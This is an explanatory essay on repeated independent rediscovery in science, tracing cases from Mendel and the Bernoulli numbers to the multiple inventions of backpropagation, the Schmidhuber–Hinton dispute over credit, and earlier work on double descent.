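# Repeated Independent Rediscovery of Ideas in Machine Learning and AI Safety

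## What counts as a rediscovery

A rediscovery occurs when people find something that was already known, unaware of the earlier work. Historians have recorded rediscoveries in most of the sciences, and researchers in machine learning and AI safety have made many too.

One example comes from medicine. The nutrition researcher Mary Tai offered doctors a way to measure the total area under a curve, such as the curve of a patient's blood sugar in the hours after a glucose drink. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area* (Tai, 1994) divides the area into small rectangles and triangles, calculates the area of each by ordinary geometry and adds them up. A correspondent wrote to the journal, in a letter quoted in Price (2010), that "Tai's mathematical model" was the trapezoidal rule. For a strip of width *w* whose sides have heights *a* and *b*, a rectangle of area *wa* plus a triangle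 of area *w*(*b* − *a*)/2 comes to *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, the area of a trapezoid. Babylonian astronomers used the rule before 50 BCE, and calculus students still learn it. Tai seems not to have known that the method already existed, and neither the referees nor the editors caught it.

### Four kinds of repetition

A multiple discovery is the same finding made by two or more people or groups working independently, at about the same time or years apart. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers, are a clear example. Takakazu Seki's work on them was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published in Switzerland in 1713 (Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

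A rediscovery happens when someone finds a result that is already on record without knowing about the earlier finding. In 1619, Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane (patterns of regular polygons in which every corner looks alike). Whitty counts at least three later classifications, by the obscure Paul Robin in 1887, the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905, and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907.

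Renaming means giving a new term to something that others already study under another term, whether or not the person doing it knows this. Sigmund Freud, for example, first used the word "psycho-analytic" in 1896 for what he described as the probing procedure of his older colleague Josef Breuer. Re-proposal means knowingly putting forward an earlier idea again in changed form. By his own 1904 account, Freud did this too when he revived Breuer's treatment at Breuer's suggestion, tried it on a large number of patients and altered the technique. Both examples come from the sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963).

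These differ in the harm they do. Re-proposing an old idea with credit does none, and may be exactly what the idea needs. Rediscovery duplicates work. Renaming splits a literature in two, so that a search under one term misses everything filed under the other. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin accused colleagues of renaming old concepts to make the concepts look original but, according to Merton, he blamed most of the trouble on ignorance, particularly among newcomers from other fields.

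### Merton's reversal

In a 1961 paper quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that discoveries made only once ("singletons") are the ones that need special explanation, although most people think this of repeated discoveries. He held that every discovery is in principle a "multiple". Scientists share knowledge and methods and work on many of the same problems, so more than one of them will usually be able to take the next step. If only one person is credited, the most likely reason is that the others stopped when the result came out. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes singletons, on this view, as forestalled multiples. He notes that Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, since people hurry because they expect rivals. The work of Henry Cavendish provides a rough check, because many of his findings were still unknown when he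 died, so they could not forestall anyone, and other scientists made them again.

Merton's idea had itself been rediscovered repeatedly. He listed Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had come upon it in the previous century or so, and traced elements of it back some 350 years to Francis Bacon. It bothered him that many people had restated the idea but few had developed it further.

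The claim's weakness is that it is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that others were on their way to a discovery that only one person made. Merton conceded part of this. He wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed, so nobody can say how many people it takes to make a discovery "inevitable". Whitty gives cases from mathematics where a second discoverer looks unlikely. In one, Tom Fowler's 1998 doctoral thesis proved a 1977 conjecture about colouring the edges of certain networks. The proof is long, relies on a computer and uses methods that a small, well-coordinated group had mastered, and Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof that year was very unlikely. A weaker version of Merton's thesis is safer. It says that repeats are common enough that one more should surprise nobody, though finding out how common they are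 requires counting them.

Merton also saw that many repeats come years after a forgotten original, because publishing a finding does not ensure that it reaches the people who could use it. He compared such a finding to a signal that gets lost in the noise of a huge information system and has to be sent again. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about the symmetric group, the group of all rearrangements of a set of objects. Peter Neumann later showed the mathematician Peter Cameron that most of the theorem was in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. According to Whitty, Cameron guessed that nobody pursued the result because it had little use until a much larger classification of groups came along.

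Merton concluded from such losses that a discovery is more likely to be noticed if several people make it independently, and that a funding body that eliminates all "wasteful duplication" may end up with no discovery at all.

### What a documented case must show

To establish an independent rediscovery, someone has to show that the two findings have the same content, that their dates are reliable, and that the earlier idea did not reach the later person.

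It can be hard to tell whether two discoveries have the same content. The conservation of energy used to be a textbook case of simultaneous discovery, but Thomas Kuhn concluded, in a passage that Whitty quotes, that its supposed discoverers had quickly and untidily produced the separate elements from which the theory soon emerged. Hindsight makes the comparison harder. In 1866 Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, published experiments on peas in which traits such as seed colour passed to later generations in regular ratios, and in 1900 three botanists supposedly rediscovered his work. Moore argues in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work* that the paper announced no major findings, that contemporaries knew it as typical science, and that it became famous through a priority dispute which led researchers to read importance into it. If Moore is right, some of the ideas that the botanists were said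 to have rediscovered were their own.

A publication date shows only the latest that someone could have had an idea. Seki and Bernoulli were both dead when their work on the Bernoulli numbers was published, in 1712 and 1713, so those dates are little help in deciding who thought of the numbers first. People's memories are also unreliable. Carl Correns, one of the three botanists credited with rediscovering Mendel's laws in 1900, dated his insight to November 1899 in one account and to October in another.

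Independence is the hardest criterion to prove because it requires showing that someone had not already encountered the idea, and a lecture, a conversation or an hour with a borrowed journal usually leaves no trace. In the standard account of 1900, given in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, Correns, Hugo de Vries and Erich Tschermak each got the results alone and learned of Mendel afterwards. Correns remembered the explanation coming to him "like a flash" as he lay awake toward morning, and reading Mendel a few weeks later. *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?* (Rheinberger, 1995) reported a page of notes among Correns's experimental records, dated 16 April 1896, that lists Mendel's dominant and recessive characters and gives the ratio of three to one. Correns had read Mendel at the outset of his own pea experiments, more than three years before the night he remembered.

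Rheinberger does not accuse Correns of lying. Mendel's way of numbering the generations may have misled Correns, who noted that the ratio seemed to contradict a cross that had given only round yellow seeds. He may then have put the page aside and forgotten it, though Rheinberger leaves open whether he retained some memory of it. Correns himself wrote in a 1925 letter that the whole question did not matter to science.

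Psychologists call mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea cryptomnesia. Merton's most useful example is a trivial one about numbering tables. In a 1956 textbook, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and his co-author numbered each table by the page it was on. An economist wrote to tell him that Dunlap and Kurtz had done the same in a 1932 handbook. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, that he could not remember ever looking in it, and that he might well have looked once, forgotten, and thought the system up afresh. He had no reason to hide anything and still could not tell whether the handbook had given him the idea, and a historian will rarely be better able to tell in such cases.

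For the same reason, a missing citation proves very little. De Vries sent Correns an early paper that did not acknowledge Mendel but used his terms "dominant" and "recessive", as Correns pointed out in an immediate reply, according to the biographical page *Carl Correns*. Authors omit sources out of carelessness or rivalry, or because they learned the idea second-hand and never knew whose it was. A citation does not prove borrowing either, since Correns credited Mendel generously while maintaining that he had reached the same findings independently. Historians have examined the three botanists' claims for decades, with various outcomes, according to Zevenhuizen (2021) in *Recognizing Mendel*.

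Sometimes there is better evidence of independence. Charles Darwin owned a book on plant hybrids by Wilhelm Focke that summarised Mendel's experiments and, by Correns's own account, led Correns to Mendel. Readers of the time had to slit the folded pages of a new book, and Fairbanks (2019), in *Mendel and Darwin*, notes that the pages about Mendel in Darwin's copy remain uncut. This rules out one way Darwin could have learned of Mendel but not others, so Fairbanks concludes, with qualifications, that Darwin did not know of him. Distance can also be evidence of independence, as with Seki in Japan and Bernoulli in Switzerland. Machine learning has few such barriers because its researchers share conferences, preprints and supervisors, so in many of its cases independence is plausible but unproved.

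### Four ways to be first

Priority is the claim to have been first and the credit that comes with it. In many disputes over priority, people conflate four achievements: having the concept, stating it formally, making it work, and naming it.

In the 1880s, Freud guessed that cocaine might be useful for the eye. He suggested that a friend, the ophthalmologist Königstein, look into it, and then left to visit his fiancée. By the time he returned, another friend, Carl Koller, had done the decisive experiments. Although Freud had the concept, he accepted that Koller was rightly called the discoverer of local anaesthesia by cocaine.

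An idea can be in use before anyone states it formally. Communication engineers had apparently relied for some time, without a proof, on the rule that the most a network can carry equals the capacity of its narrowest cut, before Ford and Fulkerson reported it as a theorem in 1954. Something similar may be true of heredity, since *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* credits the botanists of 1900, rather than Mendel, with formulating Mendel's laws.

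An idea is not always named after the person who found it first. Leonard Dickson proved a well-known theorem of algebra slightly before Joseph Wedderburn, and gave a better proof, but it is still called Wedderburn's theorem. Breuer once printed Freud's name in brackets after the term "conversion", apparently to credit him with the idea, and Freud replied that only the word was his, because the idea had come to both of them together. Tai can claim one of the four achievements. The argument over backpropagation, the procedure that trains most neural networks, is largely about which of the four should earn the credit.

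### Some terms from machine learning

Machine learning is the practice of getting a program to improve at a task from examples or experience, instead of writing out every rule by hand. The usual kind of program today is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

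*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The output *y* then goes to units in the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, which typically start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless.

Training adjusts the weights to improve a training objective, a formula that turns performance into a single number. For a network that estimates house prices, the number might be the average squared difference between the estimate and the sale price, and training reduces it by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. A system that acts, such as one that plays a game or steers a robot, often has no correct answer to compare with each move. Its designers instead write a reward function, a rule that awards points for what happens, and the system learns by trial and error to earn more points.

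Both numbers can be poor stand-ins for what somebody wants. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

The four ways to be first in this field are often to describe the concept in a paragraph of prose, state it formally as an equation, build a working program that trains successfully on real data, or give it a name that later authors can search for. Two papers may contain the same equation in different notation, or use one phrase for two different equations, so comparing titles doesn't show whether their content is the same.

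### What each kind of evidence can show

A case history based on dated papers, letters and notebooks can show that a particular finding was made twice, but not how often this happens, because historians tend to study cases that were disputed or that later turned out to matter. Counting many cases gives a better estimate of the rate, but the person counting has to decide which findings count as the same, and the count misses repeats that nobody noticed.

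Citation studies cover far more papers than any historian could read, but they measure acknowledgement, so they cannot show whether an author never saw the earlier work or saw it and forgot it, as Correns may have done. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who has access to which papers or people, are better at showing cause and effect. If researchers who lose access to earlier work start building on different work, access probably mattered. The same would not necessarily hold for AI research decades later.

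An experimenter can in principle check the record of everything that went into an AI system, which nobody can do with a person. In practice, the training text of a large model is so vast that it may well include an old paper or a later summary of it, and a "new" idea from the model then has much the same standing as Wallis's page numbers.

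## Backpropagation and its several inventors

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network affects the network's error. Between 1960 and 1987, people in at least six fields discovered it or something very close to it, several of them without knowing that anyone else had.

### How the algorithm works

Training a network requires knowing, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize), and how steeply. This slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The list of these slopes for all the weights is the gradient, and backpropagation is a way to compute it. Gradient descent uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. The method apparently goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847 (Schmidhuber,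 2022, *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*).

A very small example has one input *x*, two weights in a row and a target *t*:

*h* = *w*₁*x*

*y* = *w*₂*h*

*L* = ½(*y* − *t*)²

Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = 3 and *t* = 5. Running the network forwards gives *h* = 2 and *y* = 6. The output is too high by 1, so the loss *L* is ½.

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input:

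- The slope of the loss with respect to *y* is *y* − *t*, which is 1.
- Since *y* = *w*₂*h*, any change in *w*₂ reaches *y* multiplied by *h*. The slope for *w*₂ is therefore 1 × 2 = 2.
- In the same way, any change in *h* reaches *y* multiplied by *w*₂, so the slope for *h* is 1 × 3 = 3.
- Since *h* = *w*₁*x*, the slope for *w*₁ is the slope for *h* times *x*, or 3 × 1 = 3.

The gradient is 3 for *w*₁ and 2 for *w*₂. Both slopes are positive, so both weights should come down. Subtracting a tenth of each slope gives *w*₁ = 1.7 and *w*₂ = 2.8. The output is then 4.76, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. In a real network each unit also applies a function *f*, so the multiplication includes the slope of *f* at that unit. Where a unit feeds several others, the program adds the gradients passed back from each.

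The program works out the slope for *h* once and then reuses it. If a hundred weights fed into *h*, the calculation for each would use that same 3. The chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, justifies each multiplication but doesn't specify their order. Someone could instead trace every path from a weight to the output separately. In a network with ten layers of ten units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, a billion paths lead from one unit in the first layer to a single output. A backward pass accounts for all of them by crossing fewer than a thousand connections once each. Schmidhuber therefore defines backpropagation as the efficient way of applying the chain rule to a big network, and rejects the view that it is just the chain rule.

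### Why one backward pass is so cheap

The obvious way to estimate a slope is to change the weight slightly and measure how the loss changes. Raising *w*₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.53045, a slope of about 3.05, close to the true 3. But this takes another run of the network for every weight, or *n* + 1 runs for *n* weights. Another method carries derivatives forwards from the input and gives exact slopes, but it also needs a separate pass for each weight.

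The ratio of the computation needed for a backward pass to that needed for a forward pass hardly depends on the number of weights, as the mathematician Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*. Each elementary step of the forward calculation has one matching backward step, which takes at most a fixed multiple of the original step's computation. For a multiplication, *u* = *ab*, the program multiplies the slope for *u* by *b* to get the slope for *a*, and by *a* to get the slope for *b*. These two extra multiplications mean that, if only multiplications count, the forward and backward passes together take three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. With a million weights, nudging each weight in turn takes a million and one runs, while the backward method takes the equivalent of about three. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Philip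 Wolfe, who in 1982 was still correcting the "common misconception" that a gradient in *n* variables takes *n* + 1 times as much computation as the function. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

The saving has two conditions. First, the calculation has to end in one number, or very few, because the computation needed for the backward method grows in proportion to the number of outputs. A training loss is one number, so neural networks are an ideal case. Second, the program must store or recalculate the intermediate values from the forward run, such as *h* = 2 above, because it needs them in reverse order. Storage was a serious worry when computers had little memory.

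This reasoning works for any calculation built from differentiable steps, and the general method is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) explains that backpropagation is essentially the same method applied to a network together with its loss function. The method was also useful to people who wanted to steer aircraft, run chemical plants or check a computer's arithmetic, and some of them found it before neural network researchers did.

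### The control engineers

Henry J. Kelley published a version of backpropagation in control theory in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published another in 1961. Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system, such as an aircraft, through a series of moments to minimize a final cost. This problem has the same structure as training a network, with each moment corresponding to a layer, the control settings to the weights, and the final cost to the loss. To find out how an early setting affects the final cost, an engineer works backwards from the end.

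Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962, using only the chain rule where the others had used the calculus of variations. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, explained the connection with neural networks. If all the training examples go into one large network with an output for each example, the result is a standard optimal control problem. The formulas that network researchers had rediscovered were Kelley's and Bryson's. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) also derived backpropagation as a simplified version of the Kelley–Bryson formula. Dreyfus had an obvious stake in this conclusion, but the mathematics is correct.

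The control engineers still lacked part of the modern algorithm. According to Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, they passed derivatives from each stage to the one before by multiplying whole matrices. They did not explicitly address connections that skip a stage, or how a program can save work when most of the possible connections are missing. Schmidhuber adds that these improvements may have seemed obvious to them. The engineers were also choosing settings for a machine, not trying to make it learn from examples, though by 1973 Dreyfus was using the method to adapt parameters.

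Dreyfus presumably knew the earlier control work, since he was simplifying it. Schmidhuber leaves open whether Bryson had seen Kelley's paper when he wrote his own.

### Rounding errors in Helsinki

Seppo Linnainmaa enrolled in the University of Helsinki's first computer science class in 1967. His master's thesis, written in Finnish and completed in 1970, was about rounding error. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so each step of a long calculation introduces a tiny error, and he wanted to estimate the combined effect of these errors on the answer.

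To do that he needed to know how strongly a small disturbance at each step would affect the end result, which is what a backward pass computes. In the worked example the slope for *h* was 3, so if the computer had rounded *h* up by 0.001, the loss would have been about 0.003 too high. Linnainmaa told Griewank that he thought of calculating all these sensitivities in reverse on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970.

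Linnainmaa's method worked for any sequence of elementary operations, however they were connected, and his thesis included FORTRAN code. This is why Schmidhuber names him as the first person to publish modern backpropagation. But the thesis did not deal with neural networks or learning, and Linnainmaa did not promote his method as an efficient way to compute gradients. Some of the results appeared in English in 1976, in the numerical analysis journal *BIT*, and drew little response.

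There is no direct evidence on whether Linnainmaa knew of the control engineers' work. He had studied optimisation, but Griewank reports that it did not particularly interest him, and he was working on a different problem. It is more likely that he found the idea independently, though the evidence for this is largely his own memory of that afternoon.

Linnainmaa may not have been the first to discover even the general method. According to Griewank, a Soviet chemical engineer named Ostrovskii discovered it and used it in models of chemical processes about five years earlier. Ostrovskii and his colleagues published in 1971, a year after Linnainmaa's thesis. As with the Bernoulli numbers, the publication dates don't settle who had the idea first.

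### Werbos and the political forecast

Paul Werbos worked out his version in about 1971, while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. He said in a 1993 interview that Freud's work had led him to it. As Werbos read him, Freud held that if A causes B, an association forms from A to B, and any emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the link. Werbos turned this into a way of calculating derivatives through a network of simple neurons. The slope for *h* in the example follows the same rule, since it equals the slope for *y* times the weight between them.

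Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to a model of nationalism and social communication that the political scientist Karl Deutsch wanted to fit to real data. Schmidhuber considers its discussion of neural networks only preliminary. Werbos described the first full application to neural networks in 1981 and published it in 1982. By then he had the general algorithm, a working program, a practical use and the application that made backpropagation famous, but he had few readers and no neural network that had learned anything striking.

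Werbos almost certainly did not know of Linnainmaa's work in 1974, since it existed only in an unpublished Finnish thesis. His independence from the control engineers is much less certain. He had minored in decision and control for his master's degree, and Yu-Chi "Larry" Ho, who wrote a well-known control textbook with Bryson in 1969, sat on his doctoral committee. Werbos remembered Ho doubting that the method would work, and it amused him that people later credited Bryson and Ho with inventing it. If Werbos remembered correctly, Ho did not recognise that the method was related to formulas in his own field, but the surviving accounts do not settle whether Werbos himself already knew those formulas.

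### 1985 and 1986

David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out the algorithm in 1982. He already knew Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's rule for training a single-layer neural network. He also knew the 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of an early network called the perceptron, which described "back-propagating" errors. But Rosenblatt's method used rules of thumb to assign blame to hidden units (those between the input and the output), without calculating derivatives. Rumelhart extended the single-layer rule to several layers by treating each unit as if it were linear near its current value, and realised only afterwards that he was doing gradient descent.

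In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart said that he had not known of Werbos's work. He accepted that control engineers had found the method in the 1960s and that he and his colleagues could have searched harder for precursors, but said they had not known that any existed. His description of how he reached the idea supports this, since someone who had read Bryson or Werbos would hardly have needed to approach gradient descent by treating nonlinear functions as linear. However, this is his own account, given thirteen years after the event.

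David Parker and Yann LeCun also published versions in 1985, Parker in an MIT technical report and LeCun in French at a conference in France. LeCun's version was closely related to the modern algorithm, but it sent desired values backwards instead of derivatives. Schmidhuber lists both as related work without saying whether either man had seen anything earlier. Rumelhart counted at least three independent discoveries.

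In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short paper in *Nature*. Its abstract calls back-propagation "a new learning procedure", although earlier work had already introduced it. The paper added experiments showing that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying those features in advance.

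### The claims for Amari and Galushkin

The Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari has a good claim to end-to-end gradient training of deep networks but a weak one to backpropagation, which some histories credit to him. In 1967 he proposed training networks of many layers all at once by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch of examples. He and his student Saito also trained a five-layer network, in which two layers could learn, to separate classes of patterns that no single-layer network can separate. This work is an important precedent for modern training, but gradient descent only specifies what to do with a gradient, while backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate one. Schmidhuber, who does more than most to promote Amari's priority, also distinguishes the two and describes backpropagation as generally more efficient. In 1995 Rumelhart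 was willing to believe that Amari had made the discovery too, but said that he "didn't do anything with it", which is unfair to the 1967 work if Saito's simulation did what Schmidhuber describes.

The claim that Alexander Galushkin, a Soviet researcher, also invented backpropagation rests on work he published in Russian in 1974. The claim is unconfirmed, and Schmidhuber's chronology omits him, though it includes other Soviet work from the period. Linnainmaa's thesis appeared four years earlier and Werbos's the same year, so even if the claim is correct, Galushkin was not the first to publish the algorithm. He might, however, have been the first to publish it for neural networks, ahead of Werbos's 1982 paper. Someone who reads Russian would need to check whether the text contains the efficient backward calculation or only gradient descent. There is no sign that Galushkin knew of Werbos, or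 that anyone who published the algorithm in the 1980s knew of Galushkin.

### The argument over credit

In 2019 the Honda Foundation awarded its annual prize to Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, for his research in deep learning. In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique in which he said the announcement contained six false or misleading attributions, including one for the invention of backpropagation. He argued that Hinton's most visible papers had left out essential earlier work, and that this might explain some of the foundation's mistakes.

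In a Reddit reply reprinted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that Hinton and his co-authors had failed to cite those people in 1986 because they did not know the history. Hinton did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this had made it popular. He called press reports that he was the inventor "completely wrong", and said this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had too much credit.

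Hinton and Schmidhuber both date the invention well before 1986, and Hinton's account of Rumelhart's independence matches what Rumelhart said in 1995. They disagree about what rediscoverers owe their predecessors once they learn of the earlier work. In a 2015 post quoted by Synced, Schmidhuber wrote that anyone who reinvents something and later learns of the original must at least make this clear. He also maintains that several researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work even in later surveys. Not having known of that work in 1986 is a good reply to the complaint about the original paper, but not to a complaint about surveys written years afterwards.

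Schmidhuber is not a neutral historian. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, because his history prominently features his own team's work, and he has pressed several other disputes about deep learning. But on backpropagation he is arguing for other people, and most of the dates he relies on are easy to check.

Much of the dispute over who was first disappears once four contributions are distinguished. The control engineers had the concept and stated it formally for systems arranged in stages. Linnainmaa published the general algorithm and a program. Werbos applied it to neural networks. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed a large audience that it could train hidden layers to do something interesting, and they popularized the name. Synced also credits them with proposing the term, but Rosenblatt had used nearly the same words 24 years earlier for a different procedure.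 Hinton himself disclaims having invented backpropagation, although a prize citation uses the word "invented".

### Why it took so long

Twenty-six years passed between Kelley's paper and the one in *Nature*, and the language barrier explains little of this delay. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, but his 1976 paper was in English and attracted no more attention. Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus and Werbos all wrote in English.

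Failed attempts to publish did matter for Werbos. By his account, his committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. In a 1978 article he announced a technique for getting all the derivatives in one sweep, but the appendix explaining it was cut to meet a page limit. His application of the method to a government model of natural gas wasn't published until 1988, because his employers found the results politically awkward. These are a disappointed man's memories, but others confirm parts of them. The pattern-recognition researcher Laveen Kanal recalled that Werbos lent him the thesis in 1975 and that it got buried under other papers. Kanal wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, had mentioned multilayer neural networks.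 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also remembered in 1991 that Werbos had had the idea, and still thought it trivial and too slow to be practical. But rejection can't explain why Linnainmaa and the control engineers were neglected, because they did get published.

Minsky's complaint about speed has some merit. Schmidhuber points out that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and by then some university laboratories had desktop machines. These changes made it much easier for a researcher to try out an unfashionable idea. But the test that won Hinton over was tiny. He gave a network eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and trained it to switch on whichever output matched the input, so the three hidden units had to find a code for eight cases. Such a network has 48 connections. At three multiplications per connection, a thousand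 passes through the eight cases take a little over a million multiplications. A university mainframe could have run this demonstration in 1970, even though computers were then too weak for large applications.

A less familiar obstacle was the standard model of a neuron. Most network researchers in the 1960s used units that jumped abruptly between 0 and 1. The slope of such a function is undefined at the jump and zero everywhere else. Backpropagation multiplies by these slopes as it works backward through the network, so a zero makes every slope behind it zero too. Researchers would have had to change their units before they could use the algorithm. Widrow said later that his group had badly wanted a way to train two layers, but that backpropagation would not have worked with their units. When Werbos suggested smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied, as Werbos remembered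 it, that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

Hinton's explanation, that nobody had shown convincingly what backpropagation could do, fits what happened in his own group. When Rumelhart first told him about the method in 1982, Hinton argued that it could not work, and then that it would get stuck in local optima. He preferred Boltzmann machines. Rumelhart had doubts too, and at a meeting in 1983 he spoke about a different learning method although he had slides on backpropagation ready. Terrence Sejnowski, who had developed the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, tried backpropagation that year and found it about ten times faster. Hinton returned to it only after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. He asked his students for a volunteer to program it, but they all declined, so he wrote the program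 himself over a weekend. At first he thought the eight-input test had failed because the hidden units had not settled on the tidy code he expected, but then he saw that the error was zero.

Even the discoverer and his closest colleagues needed this much persuading, so an equation in another field's journal was unlikely to convince other researchers. A demonstration alone was not enough either, since Schmidhuber says that Amari's network had learned useful internal representations almost twenty years before the 1986 paper. The 1986 paper included a demonstration, appeared in a prominent journal, and reached readers who had begun to take neural networks seriously again. Still, until about 2010 many researchers believed that networks with many layers needed a separate stage of preliminary training. Schmidhuber's team helped to change their minds by training deep networks with plain backpropagation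 on graphics processors.

The boundaries between fields are the main reason for the duplication. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, lists three names for the calculation: the reverse mode, the full adjoint method and backpropagation. He had earlier called it "dynamic feedback", so the literature was split among at least four names. Griewank describes other discoveries unrelated to neural networks. Hachtel and colleagues used the reverse mode in the 1960s to optimise electronic circuits. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 because his supervisor had asked for a program to write efficient derivative code. Many computer scientists know it as the Baur–Strassen method, after a 1983 paper on the cost of computing gradients of rational functions. Weather forecasters laboriously wrote backward versions of their models by hand to fit them to observations.

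In the summer of 1987, months after the *Nature* paper came out, Griewank had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A colleague, Jorge Moré, challenged him to find a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself, and working on the problem led him to rediscover the reverse mode. He later telephoned Linnainmaa in Helsinki, who until then had heard very little from anyone about his own method.

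## Forgotten and disputed precedents in deep learning

The inventors of backpropagation had all found much the same calculation, so the dispute was mostly about dates and credit. In three later cases, it is also unclear how much of the new idea was in the older work. Physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had described double descent by 1990, but many people in machine learning did not know this. The core of linear attention is mathematically equivalent to a method from 1991. Highway networks and residual networks appeared seven months apart in 2015, and researchers still disagree about whether the second is just a simpler version of the first.

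### Double descent

Test error is a model's error on examples it did not see in training. Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters, such as a network's weights. With too few parameters the model misses real patterns, and with too many it fits accidents of its training data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named a different curve "double descent", in which test error falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and then falls again.

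The smallest possible case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose *y* = *βx* + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise, and we estimate the single weight *β* from one training example. The only exact fit is *y*/*x*, which equals *β* + *ε*/*x*, so a little noise produces a very large error when *x* is close to zero. With three examples, the least-squares estimate (the one with the smallest total squared error) has a variance of σ²/(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Three inputs are seldom all close to zero, so this estimate is much steadier.

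With one example and three weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. Its variance is also σ²/(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²), but *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are now features of a single example. Extra parameters therefore reduce the variance in the same way as extra data.

The general case has *n* examples and *d* features, with one weight per feature. If the features are isotropic Gaussian (independent draws from the same bell curve, here with variance 1), the average extra test error caused by noise is:

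- σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *d* is below *n* − 1
- σ²*n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) when *d* is above *n* + 1

Below the peak, the noise error is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹, where *X* is the table of training features. For Gaussian features each of these *d* entries averages 1/(*n* − *d* − 1). Above the peak the calculation uses *XX*ᵀ instead, which has *n* rows, so *n* and *d* swap places. With 100 examples the results are:

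| Features (*d*) | Calculation | Noise error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.01 |

At 99, 100 and 101 features the average is infinite.

Noise is only part of the error. Above the peak, 100 examples can't determine all the weights, and the smallest-weights solution misses, on average, a fraction 1 − *n*/*d* of the true signal. That is 9% at 110 features and 50% at 200, so a very large model does not necessarily beat the best small one. The formulas also leave out the first descent, where error falls because added features capture real patterns that a smaller model misses.

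Belkin's paper said that earlier researchers had overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues disputed this in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a letter to the same journal. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data and found the peak in error. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very many features, performance improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features, *n*/*d*, moves away from 1. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin reported that adding random features could improve a classifier that had as many features as examples. In the formulas, any extra feature, even a random one, moves the model away from the peak. According to Loog and colleagues, the curves for real data that Duin published in 2000 look much like Belkin's.

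The results from 1989 and 1990 differ from Belkin's in that Vallet varied the number of examples, while Belkin varied the number of parameters. In the linear model this difference hardly matters. With 50 features, going from 25 examples to 45 raises the noise error about tenfold, from 1.04σ² to 11.25σ². Still, *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) warns readers not to confuse the two kinds of curve, although it accepts that they are directly connected.

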